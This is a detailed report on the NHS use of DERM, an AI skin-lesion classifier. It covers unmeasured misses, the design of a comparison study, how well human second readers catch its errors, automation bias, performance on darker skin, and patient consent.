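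### Misses that nobody counts

These figures include only the melanomas that somebody found. A pathologist can confirm a melanoma only if a surgeon removes it, and doctors don't biopsy lesions that look harmless. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, the 2023 study of DERM in Birmingham and West Suffolk, points out that biopsying everyone would be unethical.

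McLauchlan and colleagues tried to address this by including only lesions that a dermatologist had also reviewed. This finds melanomas that DERM cleared but the dermatologist suspected. A melanoma that both cleared still counts as a correct all-clear. Such cases may not be rare, since the reviewer looks at photographs too. Pham and colleagues describe a study of melanomas that doctors found by photographing moles repeatedly over time. Readers recognised only 40.8% of them from a single follow-up image, and the rest stood out only beside an earlier photograph. A dermatologist seeing such a lesion for the first time would probably miss it too, so DERM may be no worse than a doctor at detecting these melanomas. But they make the true miss rate of both higher than the published one.

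After discharge, the only check is whether the patient comes back. The 2023 study counted a discharged cancer as missed if the patient returned within six months. It found none among patients assessed by the two versions of DERM it tested, so it reported a sensitivity of 100% for the whole service, including the dermatologists. Edge Health looked at more data and found 24 lesions for which patients had returned after an assessment by DERM and discharge by a dermatologist. They included one melanoma, four squamous cell carcinomas and six basal cell carcinomas, and patients returned after 16 months on average. Some of the lesions may have been harmless at the first visit. But a six-month limit would exclude many of the patients the check is meant to find, and no hospital would learn of a patient who moved away or went to a private clinic.

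The 2023 study reported that the newer version of DERM had caught all 76 melanomas, and concluded that this was enough to support removing the second read. In a published commentary, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) pointed out further problems. A quarter of the patients never had a DERM assessment, and the paper did not break down the reasons. The share of patients with a recorded skin cancer also fell sharply when the new version arrived, from 15.9% to 8.0% in Birmingham and from 15.5% to 9.7% in West Suffolk. New software would not change how many patients had cancer, and the three thought that many were still waiting for a biopsy or its result when the researchers closed the dataset.

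If the earlier rates had continued, the two hospitals would have recorded about 460 more cancers. Most of these were probably lesions that DERM had flagged, since those patients go on to a biopsy. But a melanoma that DERM cleared and a reviewer caught would not count as a miss until the biopsy result came in. The perfect score was therefore based on incomplete data, although the later monitoring figures suggest the true rate was still high.

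Authors on both sides had financial ties to companies that work on AI for skin cancer. Skin Analytics funded the 2023 study and took part in its design and analysis, and all the authors had ties to the company. Anderson, Lo and Guitera had no funding for their commentary, but Guitera had received fees from MetaOptima.

### Other classifiers against clinicians

Studies of other systems have had similar results. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues judged AI and dermatologists comparable across 11 prospective studies, but found a high risk of bias in how the researchers had chosen patients and run the tests. Another 2026 analysis, *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*, reported a sensitivity of 75.7% for AI alone and 77.3% for doctors using dermoscopy. It seems to draw on many of the same studies, so it is not independent confirmation.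 The confidence interval for AI ran from 42.8% to 92.8%, a range that includes both dangerously low and excellent sensitivity.

In individual studies, the share of melanomas caught depends heavily on the threshold for flagging a lesion. *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis* describes a study across several hospitals in which a classifier caught 92.1% of melanomas and dermatologists caught 73.4%. However, the classifier cleared only 67.3% of the other lesions, while the dermatologists cleared 82.8%. Dermatologists who flagged more lesions would also catch more melanomas. In PROVE-AI, a prospective American study that Pham and colleagues discuss, an algorithm caught 96.8% of 95 melanomas but cleared only 37.4% of the harmless lesions. Neither result shows that the software is better at telling melanomas from moles.

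A larger test of doctors, *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings*, appeared in 2026. Julien Anriot of Claude Bernard University in Lyon and colleagues compared 652 physicians with three AI models on 1,117 cases, chosen to include rare and difficult lesions and photographs of uneven quality. Each physician assessed 100 cases and chose among nine diagnostic categories. The strongest model was a version of PanDerm, a foundation model, meaning a large network that learns from many images before engineers adapt it to a particular task.

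PanDerm was right about the category 72.2% of the time when it used dermoscopic images alone. Doctors with less than three years' dermoscopy experience were right 68.2% of the time, and those with more than ten years were right 74.2% of the time. An older neural network scored 56.7%. A version of PanDerm that also used ordinary photographs and patient details scored 66.3%, lower than the simpler version.

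LaGrego (2026), in *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, reports that PanDerm correctly identified 94% of benign lesions, compared with 65% for the physicians, but that the experts caught the most cancers. PanDerm's balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.82. With a specificity of 94%, that implies a sensitivity of about 70%, so the model missed roughly three in ten cancers at that threshold.

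These results don't transfer directly to DERM, which is a different system with cautious thresholds. But they suggest that the answer depends on which doctor would otherwise see the patient. Software could miss fewer melanomas than a junior doctor but more than a consultant with ten years' practice.

### A study that could answer the question

NICE has asked for a comparison between a well-established teledermatology service that uses DERM autonomously and one that doesn't. A randomised trial of the two would need to be very large. Suppose both services catch about 95% of melanomas, and the NHS wants to rule out DERM catching 2 percentage points fewer. By the usual calculation, a trial with a 90% chance of ruling this out if the services are equally good would need about 2,500 melanomas in each group. In the company's data, 2.1% of lesions with a known outcome were melanomas. At that rate,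 the trial would need about 240,000 lesions in all.

It would be cheaper to have DERM and a dermatologist assess the same lesions. The size of the study then depends on how often they disagree about melanomas. If they disagree on 6%, the number of melanomas needed is

(1.96 + 1.28)² × 0.06 / 0.02² ≈ 1,600.

That is about 75,000 lesions, fewer than DERM assessed in the two years of monitoring data. The 6% is a guess, and if the true figure were 9%, the study would need 50% more melanomas. But the NHS clearly has enough patients. The dermatologists would have to record, before seeing DERM's label, whether they would discharge each patient. Any patient with a lesion that either the dermatologist or DERM flagged as suspicious would stay on the pathway.

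This design would still not count melanomas that both the AI and the doctor had cleared. Researchers could find many of these by checking discharged patients against the national cancer registry for about three years, which is easily long enough to include a return after 16 months. A panel could compare the site of any later melanoma with the stored photographs and judge whether it was already there. Researchers could also invite a random sample of discharged patients back after a year for more photographs, which might reveal slow changes the patients had not noticed.

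Edge Health suggested smaller audits, in which dermatologists would review about 660 cleared lesions every four months at first. Like a weekly sample of all-clears, these audits could detect a collapse in DERM's performance but not a small difference between DERM and dermatologists. To detect a small difference, the NHS would need the larger study, ideally with independent researchers holding the data. The study would be easiest to run while dermatologists still review DERM's all-clears, because a hospital that ends those reviews no longer has dermatologists' decisions to compare with DERM's.

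## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Reviewers probably catch about three in five of the cancers that DERM wrongly clears, but they also keep back many patients whom DERM was right to discharge. If a reviewer accepts a wrong all-clear, the patient is no safer than if nobody had looked. Researchers call this automation bias when the reviewer let the software's result outweigh their own judgement or other evidence. If a reviewer overrules a correct all-clear, a healthy patient has more checks, and the service loses time that the software was meant to save.

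### What second readers have found

NICE estimates that a second read raises the share of cancers caught from 95% to around 98%, which implies that reviewers find about 3 of every 5 cancers that DERM misses. Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions for referral*, based the estimate on a single evaluation in Leicestershire. They had to remove its confidential numbers from the published version, so readers can't tell how many cancers the evaluation involved.

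The same team used company data from Birmingham and London to estimate the effect of autonomous use. DERM would clear about half of the lesions it can assess. Slightly under 1% of all the lesions would be cancers it wrongly cleared. Most of these would be basal cell carcinomas, and only 0.2% of all the lesions would be missed melanomas or squamous cell carcinomas. For 1,000 lesions, a reviewer would spend about 42 hours checking 500 all-clears at five minutes each. At the rate NICE assumes, the reviewer would find about six cancers, one of them a melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma.

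Three evaluations have counted what second readers did in practice. The 2023 study covered Birmingham and West Suffolk, and NIHR ARC KSS's *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)* covered four sites. The newest, *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026), followed the first three months of DERM at a hospital trust in Greater Manchester from November 2024.

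| | Results reviewed | Reviewer overruled DERM | Cancers found among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, older version | 1,393 | 502 (36%) | 11 |
| West Suffolk, older version | 168 | 81 (48%) | 1 |
| Birmingham, newer version | 1,486 | 588 (40%) | 0 |
| West Suffolk, newer version | 297 | 146 (49%) | 0 |
| Four sites | about 2,100 | 754 (36%) | 7 |
| Greater Manchester | 311 | 80 (26%) | 4 |

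In Birmingham and West Suffolk, second readers found one cancer for every 279 results they checked. Across the four sites the figure is about one in 300, and most of those cancers were low-risk basal cell carcinomas. In Greater Manchester, second readers found one for every 78 results, a total of one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas. Four cancers are too few to establish a rate, but they make it hard to believe that later versions of DERM never clear a cancer. The zeros in the table were already doubtful because, as Anderson, Lo and Guitera pointed out, many biopsy results seemed to be outstanding.

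A second read of "benign" results also can't catch a cancer that DERM has given a different low-risk label. In Greater Manchester, DERM labelled three cancers, including an invasive melanoma, as actinic keratosis, a pre-cancer. These patients still saw a dermatologist because the trust gives appointments to people with that label. Earnshaw and colleagues warn that such patients could be left waiting if a service treated the label as low priority.

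### What overruling DERM costs

At Skin Analytics' figures of five minutes for a second read and ten for a full review of photographs, the time saved on each all-clear, compared with ordinary teledermatology, is

10 − 5 − (10 × share overruled) minutes.

The saving is one minute per patient if the reviewer overrules 40% of all-clears and nothing if they overrule half. In Birmingham, the newer version of DERM marked 1,486 patients for discharge, which could have saved 248 hours without a second read. Second reads would have taken 124 of those hours and full reviews of the 588 overruled cases another 98, leaving a saving of 26 hours. In West Suffolk, the saving on 297 patients would have been about 25 minutes in total.

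The two hospitals' own dermatologists saved more than this, because the second readers worked with Skin Analytics. But those readers were also consultant dermatologists, and England has too few of them. The saving is larger in a service that would otherwise see patients in person. In Greater Manchester, a five-minute read for every patient, followed by a 20-minute appointment for 26% of them, still saves about ten minutes per patient.

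In the four-site evaluation, DERM returned £1.70 for every £1 spent in hospitals, which could rise to £2.00 without the second read. In the one community clinic, the return would fall from £1.10 to £1.00 without it, though that site had only 537 patients.

Some of the overruling was probably needless. Hospital dermatologists later discharged 36% of the patients whom second readers had kept from being discharged in Birmingham and West Suffolk, and 41% in the four-site evaluation, so in those cases another consultant agreed with DERM. In the rest, the reviewer may have had a good reason unrelated to cancer, such as an irregular mole that needed monitoring. Reviewers also have an incentive to be cautious, because they may have to answer for discharging a patient with melanoma but face no penalty for a needless referral.

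In Birmingham and West Suffolk, reviewers kept back about 110 patients for each cancer they found. If a missed cancer is 200 times as bad as a needless referral, the second read is worth doing. But if most of these cancers were basal cell carcinomas, as in the four-site evaluation, that ratio is much too high and the second read does not look worthwhile. Its main benefit is catching the occasional melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma, and nobody has published enough data to show how often reviewers find one.

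### Cancers that fool both

The cancers that DERM misses seem to be harder than average for dermatologists to catch too. According to Edge Health, dermatologists working from photographs catch about 92% of melanomas. If they also caught 92% of the melanomas DERM missed, DERM and a reviewer together would catch 99.6%. NICE puts the combined rate at 98% for all skin cancers, which implies that reviewers find only 60% of DERM's misses.

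*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) examines dermoscopic images that both experts and AI get wrong, and attributes the errors to ambiguity in the images. A second opinion on the same ambiguous photograph won't help much, but a better photograph or the patient's account of how the lesion has changed might. In Birmingham and West Suffolk, the second readers had the patient's history and the smartphone pictures, but not the extra pictures from a larger camera that hospital dermatologists could see for some patients.

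### Reading lesions with the software's help

People who want a clinician involved often cite experiments in which doctors and software do better together. An influential early one is by Tschandl and colleagues (2020). According to *Man, Machine, or Both?*, clinicians working with the software outperformed both clinicians alone and software alone, and the least experienced clinicians gained most.

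Later research has mostly found the same. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* summarises several pooled analyses. With AI, generalist doctors caught 92.5% of cancers, up from 64.6% without it, but they also raised more false alarms. Expert dermatologists improved only from 84.2% to 86.3%. All of these studies used selected images in experimental settings, which are more controlled than an ordinary clinic.

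A doctor's review doesn't always improve much on the AI's own diagnosis. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, 41 clinicians judged images with and without help from PanDerm, an AI model. Their accuracy rose from 69% to 80% with its help, but PanDerm alone did as well as the clinicians using it.

The best evidence from a real clinic is a study of 22 dermatologists and 228 lesions, 38 of them melanomas. It was the only prospective study of dermatologists working with AI that Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues could include in their pooled results. Without the AI software, Moleanalyzer pro, the dermatologists caught 32 of the melanomas and correctly ruled out melanoma in 72.1% of the other lesions. With it, they ruled out melanoma in 83.7%. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues report that the dermatologists' sensitivity with the software was 91.9%, but their figure for overall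 accuracy, 86.4%, is possible only if the dermatologists caught all 38 melanomas. Jani and colleagues report that they did, in what appears to be the same study.

These results are a good argument for software that advises a clinician, but a weaker one for DERM's second read. In the experiments, the doctor judged every lesion, so the software could alert them to a melanoma they would have missed. A second reader sees only the lesions that DERM has cleared, so its result can reassure the doctor but can't alert them to a melanoma.

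### Doctors given wrong advice

Tschandl and colleagues also gave some clinicians bad advice, and concluded that "faulty AI can mislead the entire spectrum of clinicians, including experts". Other researchers have since measured the size of this effect.

In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, 50 GPs assessed skin lesions with a fictitious AI tool. Correct advice raised their accuracy from 73.6% to 86.8%. When the advice was wrong, only 10% of them disagreed with it. GPs who knew more dermatology were better at rejecting wrong advice.

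*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was right to 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

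Pathologists were harder to mislead in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where wrong advice from the software overturned a correct first opinion in 7% of consultations. They gave their own opinion before they saw its advice, which may explain part of the difference from the radiologists, although the tasks also differed. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them worse.

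One possible remedy is for software to withhold its result when it is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with physicians and other clinicians. On cases where the AI was wrong, its advice cut their accuracy from 63% to 53%, and withholding uncertain results brought it back to 62%. But the clinicians missed more diagnoses when results were withheld, and for melanoma a missed diagnosis is worse than a false alarm.

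It's hard to say how much of this applies to DERM. The 2023 study of Birmingham and West Suffolk argued that automation bias was unlikely there because doctors were generally sceptical of AI. Second readers overrule between a quarter and a half of all-clears, so they are certainly not approving them automatically. But they could still accept the wrong ones if the melanomas DERM clears are those that look most harmless. Their scepticism may also fade. The radiologists saw only ten correct suggestions before the errors began, whereas a second reader may check nearly 300 correct all-clears before seeing a cancer.

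### Tool, checker or expert

How much weight doctors give the software's assessment may depend on when they see it. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 clinicians who detect melanoma, most of them in Australia and New Zealand. (Melanographers are technicians who photograph and screen skin.) Twenty-five had used AI tools.

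Some clinicians treated AI as one piece of information among many, alongside the patient's history and other moles. Many looked at it only after making up their own minds, as a check. One GP's team made a point of examining every patient through a dermatoscope before running any analysis, and a dermatologist warned that looking at the AI first would distort the clinician's judgement. A few clinicians used it as a second opinion when they couldn't decide. One dermatologist said they would remove a lesion the AI called benign if they still disagreed.

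Consulting the AI only after making a diagnosis protects the doctor's judgement, but it can make the check useless. Several clinicians mostly valued the AI for confirming what they already thought. If a doctor wrongly decides that a mole is harmless and the software gives the same result, the doctor will feel more confident in the mistake. Partridge and colleagues doubted that AI informed the decisions of experienced clinicians who used it this way.

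The interviewees were most worried about AI as an expert guide that clinicians consult before they have formed a view. Partridge and colleagues argue that this makes clinicians feel obliged to follow it. Doctors ought to use the best information available, so if the AI is the acknowledged expert, ignoring it is hard to justify. But a doctor who feels this way may also feel that the machine is accountable for the result. The clinicians seemed more comfortable overruling AI when they had consulted it only as a checker or second opinion.

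DERM's second read follows the order these clinicians distrusted. The reviewer receives a case because DERM has classified it as benign, so they know the software's result before they open the photograph.

### Losing the skill

Reviewers also need to maintain their own skills. New melanographers told Partridge and colleagues that they had relied on AI, partly because they feared missing a melanoma. One who used it regularly asked what would happen to her clinical skills if it were taken away. Dermatologists interviewed for Jones's *User and Developer Views on Using AI Technologies* (2025) worried that GPs would lose the ability to recognise skin lesions.

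Loss of skill among doctors who use AI to diagnose skin lesions is still a fear, and the evidence of actual loss comes from colonoscopy. Earnshaw and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at several hospitals, which suggested that doctors who perform colonoscopies may become less skilled after working with AI. The study was observational, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed.

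Members of the public asked Jones whether losing this skill would matter if the AI were more accurate than the doctor. It might not matter much when the software decides alone, but it clearly matters when a doctor does a second read, because a reviewer who can no longer recognise an unusual melanoma without help can't correct the software when it misses one.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer first needs enough time. Nobody has shown that five minutes is sufficient, and a hospital short of dermatologists will be tempted to allow less. The reviewer also needs the patient's history, the best pictures available, including any from a larger camera, and the power to ask for a new photograph or an appointment. Without these, they are likely to misjudge the same lesions as DERM.

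Reviewers also need to form an opinion before they see the software's result. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues that combining separate human and machine judgements is more accurate than showing people the machine's advice, and its data include biopsy decisions by 37 dermatologists. Hiding DERM's label isn't enough if the queue contains only cases it has cleared, because reviewers can then infer the label. A hospital could mix in cases that DERM has flagged, which dermatologists have to read anyway, and ask reviewers to record a decision on each case before the label appears. But reviewers might then spend ten minutes on every case instead of five, which would eliminate the time saving.

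Reviewers also need the authority to disagree with the machine. In Birmingham and West Suffolk, a second reader could overrule DERM and send the case straight to a hospital dermatologist. That freedom could shrink if managers started to treat a high overturn rate as a fault, since every overruled result reduces the capacity that DERM was bought to create. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* suggests software that requires a clinician to acknowledge an AI result before anything else happens, but this would not show that the clinician had looked at the case properly.

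A better test would be to mix stored photographs of melanomas into the queue and count how many the reviewer catches. Adding one for every 20 all-clears would increase reading time by about 5%. Over 1,500 all-clears, the reviewers would see 75 melanomas, enough to estimate their catch rate to within about 11 percentage points. The most useful photographs would be of melanomas that DERM had cleared. Most of the known ones were found because a dermatologist spotted them, so reviewers would probably score better on the test than they do on DERM's real misses. If they still scored badly, the hospital would know that its second read was protecting very few patients.

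## Does the system work on black and brown skin?

DERM probably works on black and brown skin, but there is too little evidence to show how well. Skin Analytics says that since 2020 DERM has identified every melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma and basal cell carcinoma it has assessed in these patients. In 2024 the company gave NICE a count of 27 cancers, which is too few to rule out a miss rate several times higher than the one for white patients.

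### Few patients and fewer cancers

Hospitals usually record skin colour on the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts people into six types by how their skin reacts to the sun. Types 5 and 6 are brown and black skin. NICE says most of the evidence on DERM comes from types 1 to 3. DERM-003 had no participants with black skin. In DERM-005, 1% of participants had black skin, probably fewer than ten people.

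The main reason is that skin cancer is much rarer in these groups. Fewer than 1 in 200 skin cancers diagnosed in the UK are in Black or Asian patients. Skin Analytics said in comments collected in NICE's *Diagnostics Consultation Document* that Black and Asian patients make up 3.3% of urgent skin cancer referrals. About 0.4% of their referrals lead to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 6.6% for White patients. England has about 650,000 urgent referrals a year, so that comes to roughly 21,000 Black and Asian patients and 85 cancers.

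Black and Asian patients are also more likely to have lesions on the palms and soles, which carry a higher risk of cancer. DERM cannot assess palms, soles or nails, so its results for skin types 5 and 6 cover only lesions elsewhere on the body.

Training images come mostly from white patients too. Many researchers train classifiers on HAM10000, a public collection of images from Austria and Australia with about 20 light-skinned patients for every dark-skinned one. In *Predictive Representativity*, Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025) point out that this may match the ratio among patients who get skin cancer. They argue that a collection can mirror the population and still have too few examples for a classifier to learn what cancer looks like on dark skin.

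Skin Analytics made a similar comparison when it asked NICE to remove any suggestion of selection bias. It said skin types 5 and 6 accounted for 3% of DERM's lesions with a confirmed diagnosis, close to the 3.3% of urgent patients who are Black or Asian. This is a good answer to the charge that the company avoided these patients, but the number of cancers among them is still small.

### What 19 out of 19 proves

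A hospital clinician told NICE that DERM had assessed about 1,000 patients with skin types 5 and 6 and caught all 19 of their cancers. The clinician was quoting performance data that Skin Analytics had presumably shared with the hospital. The company's own figure was 27 out of 27 cancers caught, from 1,981 lesions. The 19 are probably among the 27, so the two results shouldn't be added together.

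If DERM missed 15% of cancers in these patients, it would have an 85% chance of catching each one and about a 5% chance (0.85 to the power of 19) of catching all 19. By the usual 95% standard, 15% is roughly the highest miss rate that fits the result. The same calculation gives the limit for other perfect scores.

| Cancers, all caught | Highest miss rate that still fits |
|---|---|
| 19 | 15% |
| 27 | 10% |
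| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A stricter convention, which allows for error in both directions, gives slightly higher limits on the miss rate. Skin Analytics' *Instructions for Use* (2026) reports a separate study in which a version of DERM caught all 19 squamous cell carcinomas. It puts the lower limit for sensitivity at 82.4%, which means a miss rate of up to 17.6%.

The 27 cancers also include three types of cancer. If five were melanomas, which is a guess, the miss rate for melanoma alone could be as high as 45%. The independent evaluation summarised by NIHR ARC KSS found similar sensitivity across skin types, but it labelled this analysis exploratory, and only 4.1% of its cases were skin types 5 and 6.

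Skin Analytics may already have much better evidence. It now says 6 to 8% of its NHS cases involve skin types 5 and 6. If that holds for the 116,419 lesions in its latest monitoring data, about 7,000 to 9,000 came from these patients. At the earlier rate of 27 cancers in 1,981 lesions, these would include roughly 95 to 125 cancers. If DERM caught all of 100 cancers, the highest plausible miss rate would fall to 3%, about what it achieves for melanoma overall. But McLauchlan and colleagues did not break their results down by skin type, and the company's web page on equality gives no count.

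### Other classifiers on darker skin

Independent researchers have mostly found that classifiers do worse on darker skin. In *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, Tjiu and Lu (2025) combined six studies that reported results by skin type. Overall, the classifiers gave a randomly chosen cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless lesion 89% of the time on lighter skin (types 1 to 3) and 82% of the time on darker skin (types 4 to 6), which correspond to AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.82. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though the studies tested different systems on different kinds of photograph.

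Morales-Forero and colleagues trained five standard neural networks on HAM10000 and tested them on 167 dermoscopic images from Bogotá. All five were worse at identifying cancers in skin types 4 to 6 than in types 2 and 3. The networks had different designs but the same training images, so the images are the likely cause. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were so few test images.

Changing the training method can narrow the gap. *LesionTABE* (2026) describes a technique for reducing skin-tone bias. In tests on images from a different source than the training set, the technique improved a measure of equal performance by 34%, but only to 0.56. A score of 1 would mean that the software found cancers equally well in every group.

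Consumer apps performed poorly on both light and dark skin. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* tested four, including ChatGPT. They named the right condition in 34 of 136 attempts (25.0%) on skin types 1 and 2 and in 25 of 136 (18.4%) on types 5 and 6, a difference that could be due to chance.

Skin Analytics warns against extrapolating from DERM's good results to other algorithms. By the same reasoning, the failures of other systems don't prove that DERM has a weakness, but they are a reason to expect one until someone has ruled it out. DERM could have a weakness despite its perfect score, because a classifier that ranks lesions less accurately on dark skin can still catch nearly every cancer if its threshold is very cautious, though it will raise more false alarms. A weakness in DERM might therefore show up first as healthy Black and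 Asian patients being kept on the urgent pathway. NICE wants evidence on false alarms in this group as well as on missed cancers.

### The second read as a safeguard

NICE's conditional approval calls for a healthcare professional to review results for patients with skin types 5 and 6. NHS England calls its version a "dual pathway", in which the images also go to a dermatologist-led teledermatology clinic. The clinician who reported the 19 cancers also supported this arrangement and thought it did not worsen patients' care. Skin Analytics describes NICE's position as "cautious but understandable", but also tells hospitals that this is guidance they can consider locally.

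The rule adds little work. Skin Analytics says it affects 2 to 4% of patients, those with skin types 5 and 6 whom DERM would otherwise discharge. Even at 4% of 650,000 referrals, five-minute reviews would take about 2,200 hours a year, or the work of one and a half dermatologists.

The benefit is harder to judge. Of 1,000 White patients on the urgent pathway, about 66 have cancer by the company's figures. If DERM misses 3% of those cancers, it wrongly reassures two people. Of 1,000 Black or Asian patients, about four have cancer, so even if DERM missed 15% of those cancers, it would wrongly reassure fewer than one person. An all-clear would be more reliable for Black and Asian patients, but those who had cancer would be five times as likely as White patients with cancer to have it missed.

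Reviewers would find more missed cancers if they spent their time on White patients. The better arguments for the rule are that people with cancer should have a similar chance of being diagnosed whatever their skin colour, and that reviews produce the missing evidence.

Human reviewers may also be less accurate on darker skin. *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones* (Ding, Chin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of doctors and medical students. Accuracy was lower on darker skin in 11 studies, higher in three and not significantly different in two. Most of the studies were picture quizzes, half involved only medical students, and Ding, Chin and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. In one study, AI help widened the gap for generalist doctors by improving their accuracy more on light skin than on dark, while the gap for dermatologists was not significant.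 This is a reason to have a dermatologist do the second read, which NHS England's version ensures but NICE's wording does not.

### Later diagnosis and the charge of exclusion

In 2024 Skin Analytics warned NICE that "excluding patients with black or brown skin from accessing DERM pathways" could worsen existing inequalities. It cited national figures on how patients reach a diagnosis:

| | Skin cancers diagnosed on the urgent pathway | Melanomas found at stage 1 or 2 |
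|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 48.9% | 79% |
| Asian patients | 60.6% | 86% |
| White patients | 67.3% | 94% or more |

The stage figure in the last row covers all other groups, not only White patients. The rest of the skin cancers are found through other routes, including routine lists on which patients may wait up to 12 months. The company says more patients with darker skin end up on these slow lists because doctors are less accurate at assessing darker skin. That is plausible, but these patients may also seek help later, and melanomas on the soles of the feet are easy to overlook.

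The company was objecting to a draft that would have limited DERM to research. One respondent, a co-author of a DERM study, did suggest using the technology only on skin types with good evidence of accuracy. NICE's final guidance instead lets patients with skin types 5 and 6 use the DERM pathway and also get a review. The warning is a good argument against excluding these patients, but a weak one against giving them a second read.

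Skin Analytics promises these patients that DERM will free appointments for people on routine lists. The second read also does little to reduce this benefit, because one and a half dermatologists' time is small compared with whatever DERM saves across England. The company also proposes using DERM before the GP decides where to refer someone. This could help patients whose cancers GPs fail to suspect, but not those with a lesion on the sole, which DERM can't assess at that stage either.

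Daly, the founder and chief executive of Skin Analytics, points out in *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS* that DERM has approval to discharge patients of every skin type without review. But the company's instructions say that DERM "should be used with caution" on skin types 5 and 6. A hospital that dropped the review would have to explain what other caution it was taking.

### A poor measure of colour

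The rule depends on someone assigning a Fitzpatrick type, but the scale was not designed to measure skin colour. In *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025) note the criticism that the scale has finer categories for light skin than for dark skin. They trained classifiers with different groupings of the types, found that the grouping affected the results, and recommended that researchers use a different scale.

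The way researchers group skin tones also affects the size of the gap they find. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025), the same classifiers showed larger gaps when skin tones were divided into six groups instead of three. Some of the increase came from groups so small that a few errors had a large effect. *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025) found that group averages can also hide poor accuracy for people whose skin tone is unusual within their group.

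NICE's clinical experts preferred spectrophotometry, which estimates melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, by measuring how skin reflects light. An earlier version of the evidence plan said that studies should "ideally" use it. A research team at the University of Birmingham agreed that the Fitzpatrick scale was not ideal but pointed out that it was the standard. NHS England said that few services had the equipment for spectrophotometry, and the clinician with the 19 cancers thought that requiring it would mean never collecting enough data. NICE revised its text in March 2026, and the current *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) accepts Fitzpatrick types or another validated scale.

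That was probably the right decision, but inaccurate labelling could undermine the little evidence there is. About 11% of DERM's lesions with a known outcome are cancers, compared with 1.4% of those labelled skin type 5 or 6. If staff had mislabelled 1 in 20 of the company's 1,981 type 5 and 6 lesions, and those 99 really came from white patients, they would include about ten cancers, more than a third of the group's 27. The 1 in 20 is a guess, but checking the labels on 27 photographs would be quick. It would also be worthwhile, because NICE's plan lists accuracy on types 5 and 6 as essential evidence, without which the committee cannot recommend routine use.

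### What US regulators asked of DermaSensor

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced the same shortage of evidence in January 2024, when it authorised DermaSensor, the handheld device for doctors who are not dermatologists. The maker, DermaSensor (2023), had announced "promising results" across skin types, but the FDA record reproduced in Innolitics' *DEN230008* (2024) warns that there is less data on melanoma in types 4 to 6. It says that the decision to refer these patients for suspicious pigmented lesions "should be primarily based on clinical concern". It also excludes use on palms, soles and lesions under the nails. The Hospitalist reports that the FDA required the company to test the device further, in more demographic groups, after it went on sale.

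DermaSensor is easier to regulate in this way because a doctor is always holding it and can ignore the score. With DERM, that judgement has to come from the second read. The American warning starts at skin type 4, while NICE's rule starts at type 5. Skin Analytics says it has tested DERM mostly on types 1 to 4, but NICE describes the evidence as mainly from types 1 to 3. Tjiu and Lu, and Morales-Forero and colleagues, both included type 4 in the group for which classifiers did worse. In England, a patient with type 4 skin can be discharged without anyone reviewing the photograph.

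## Must patients be told about the AI, and may they refuse it?

A hospital should tell patients if software may discharge them without a doctor looking, and should let them refuse without facing a long delay. NHS England and NICE both call for informed consent before DERM reads an image, meaning that patients agree after they have understood what will happen, what could go wrong and what the alternatives are. People disagree much more about AI that only advises a dermatologist. Some think patients should always know about it and be able to refuse it. Others think doctors should mention it only if it could affect the patient's choice, and others think doctors have no special duty to mention it.

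### A right to refuse

Thomas Ploug of Aalborg University and Søren Holm of the University of Manchester argue that patients may insist on a diagnosis made by a doctor. Patients can't refuse AI they don't know about, so doctors also have to tell them about it. In a set of slides, Holm (2024) lists a minimum right to know that AI was involved and how, and adds a right to "human only" care.

Their reasons go beyond accuracy. *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (Hatherley, 2024) describes their argument that patients have a right to act on rational concerns about the future, such as a few companies monopolising diagnosis. A patient could refuse DERM because they don't want the NHS to depend on one supplier, even if they thought it more accurate than a dermatologist. A published reply, *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment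 planning* (2020), accepts the right but rejects this reason for it, because somebody would have to judge each patient's ideology or religion. That is a good objection, and it would be simpler to let patients refuse AI without giving a reason, as they can with an operation.

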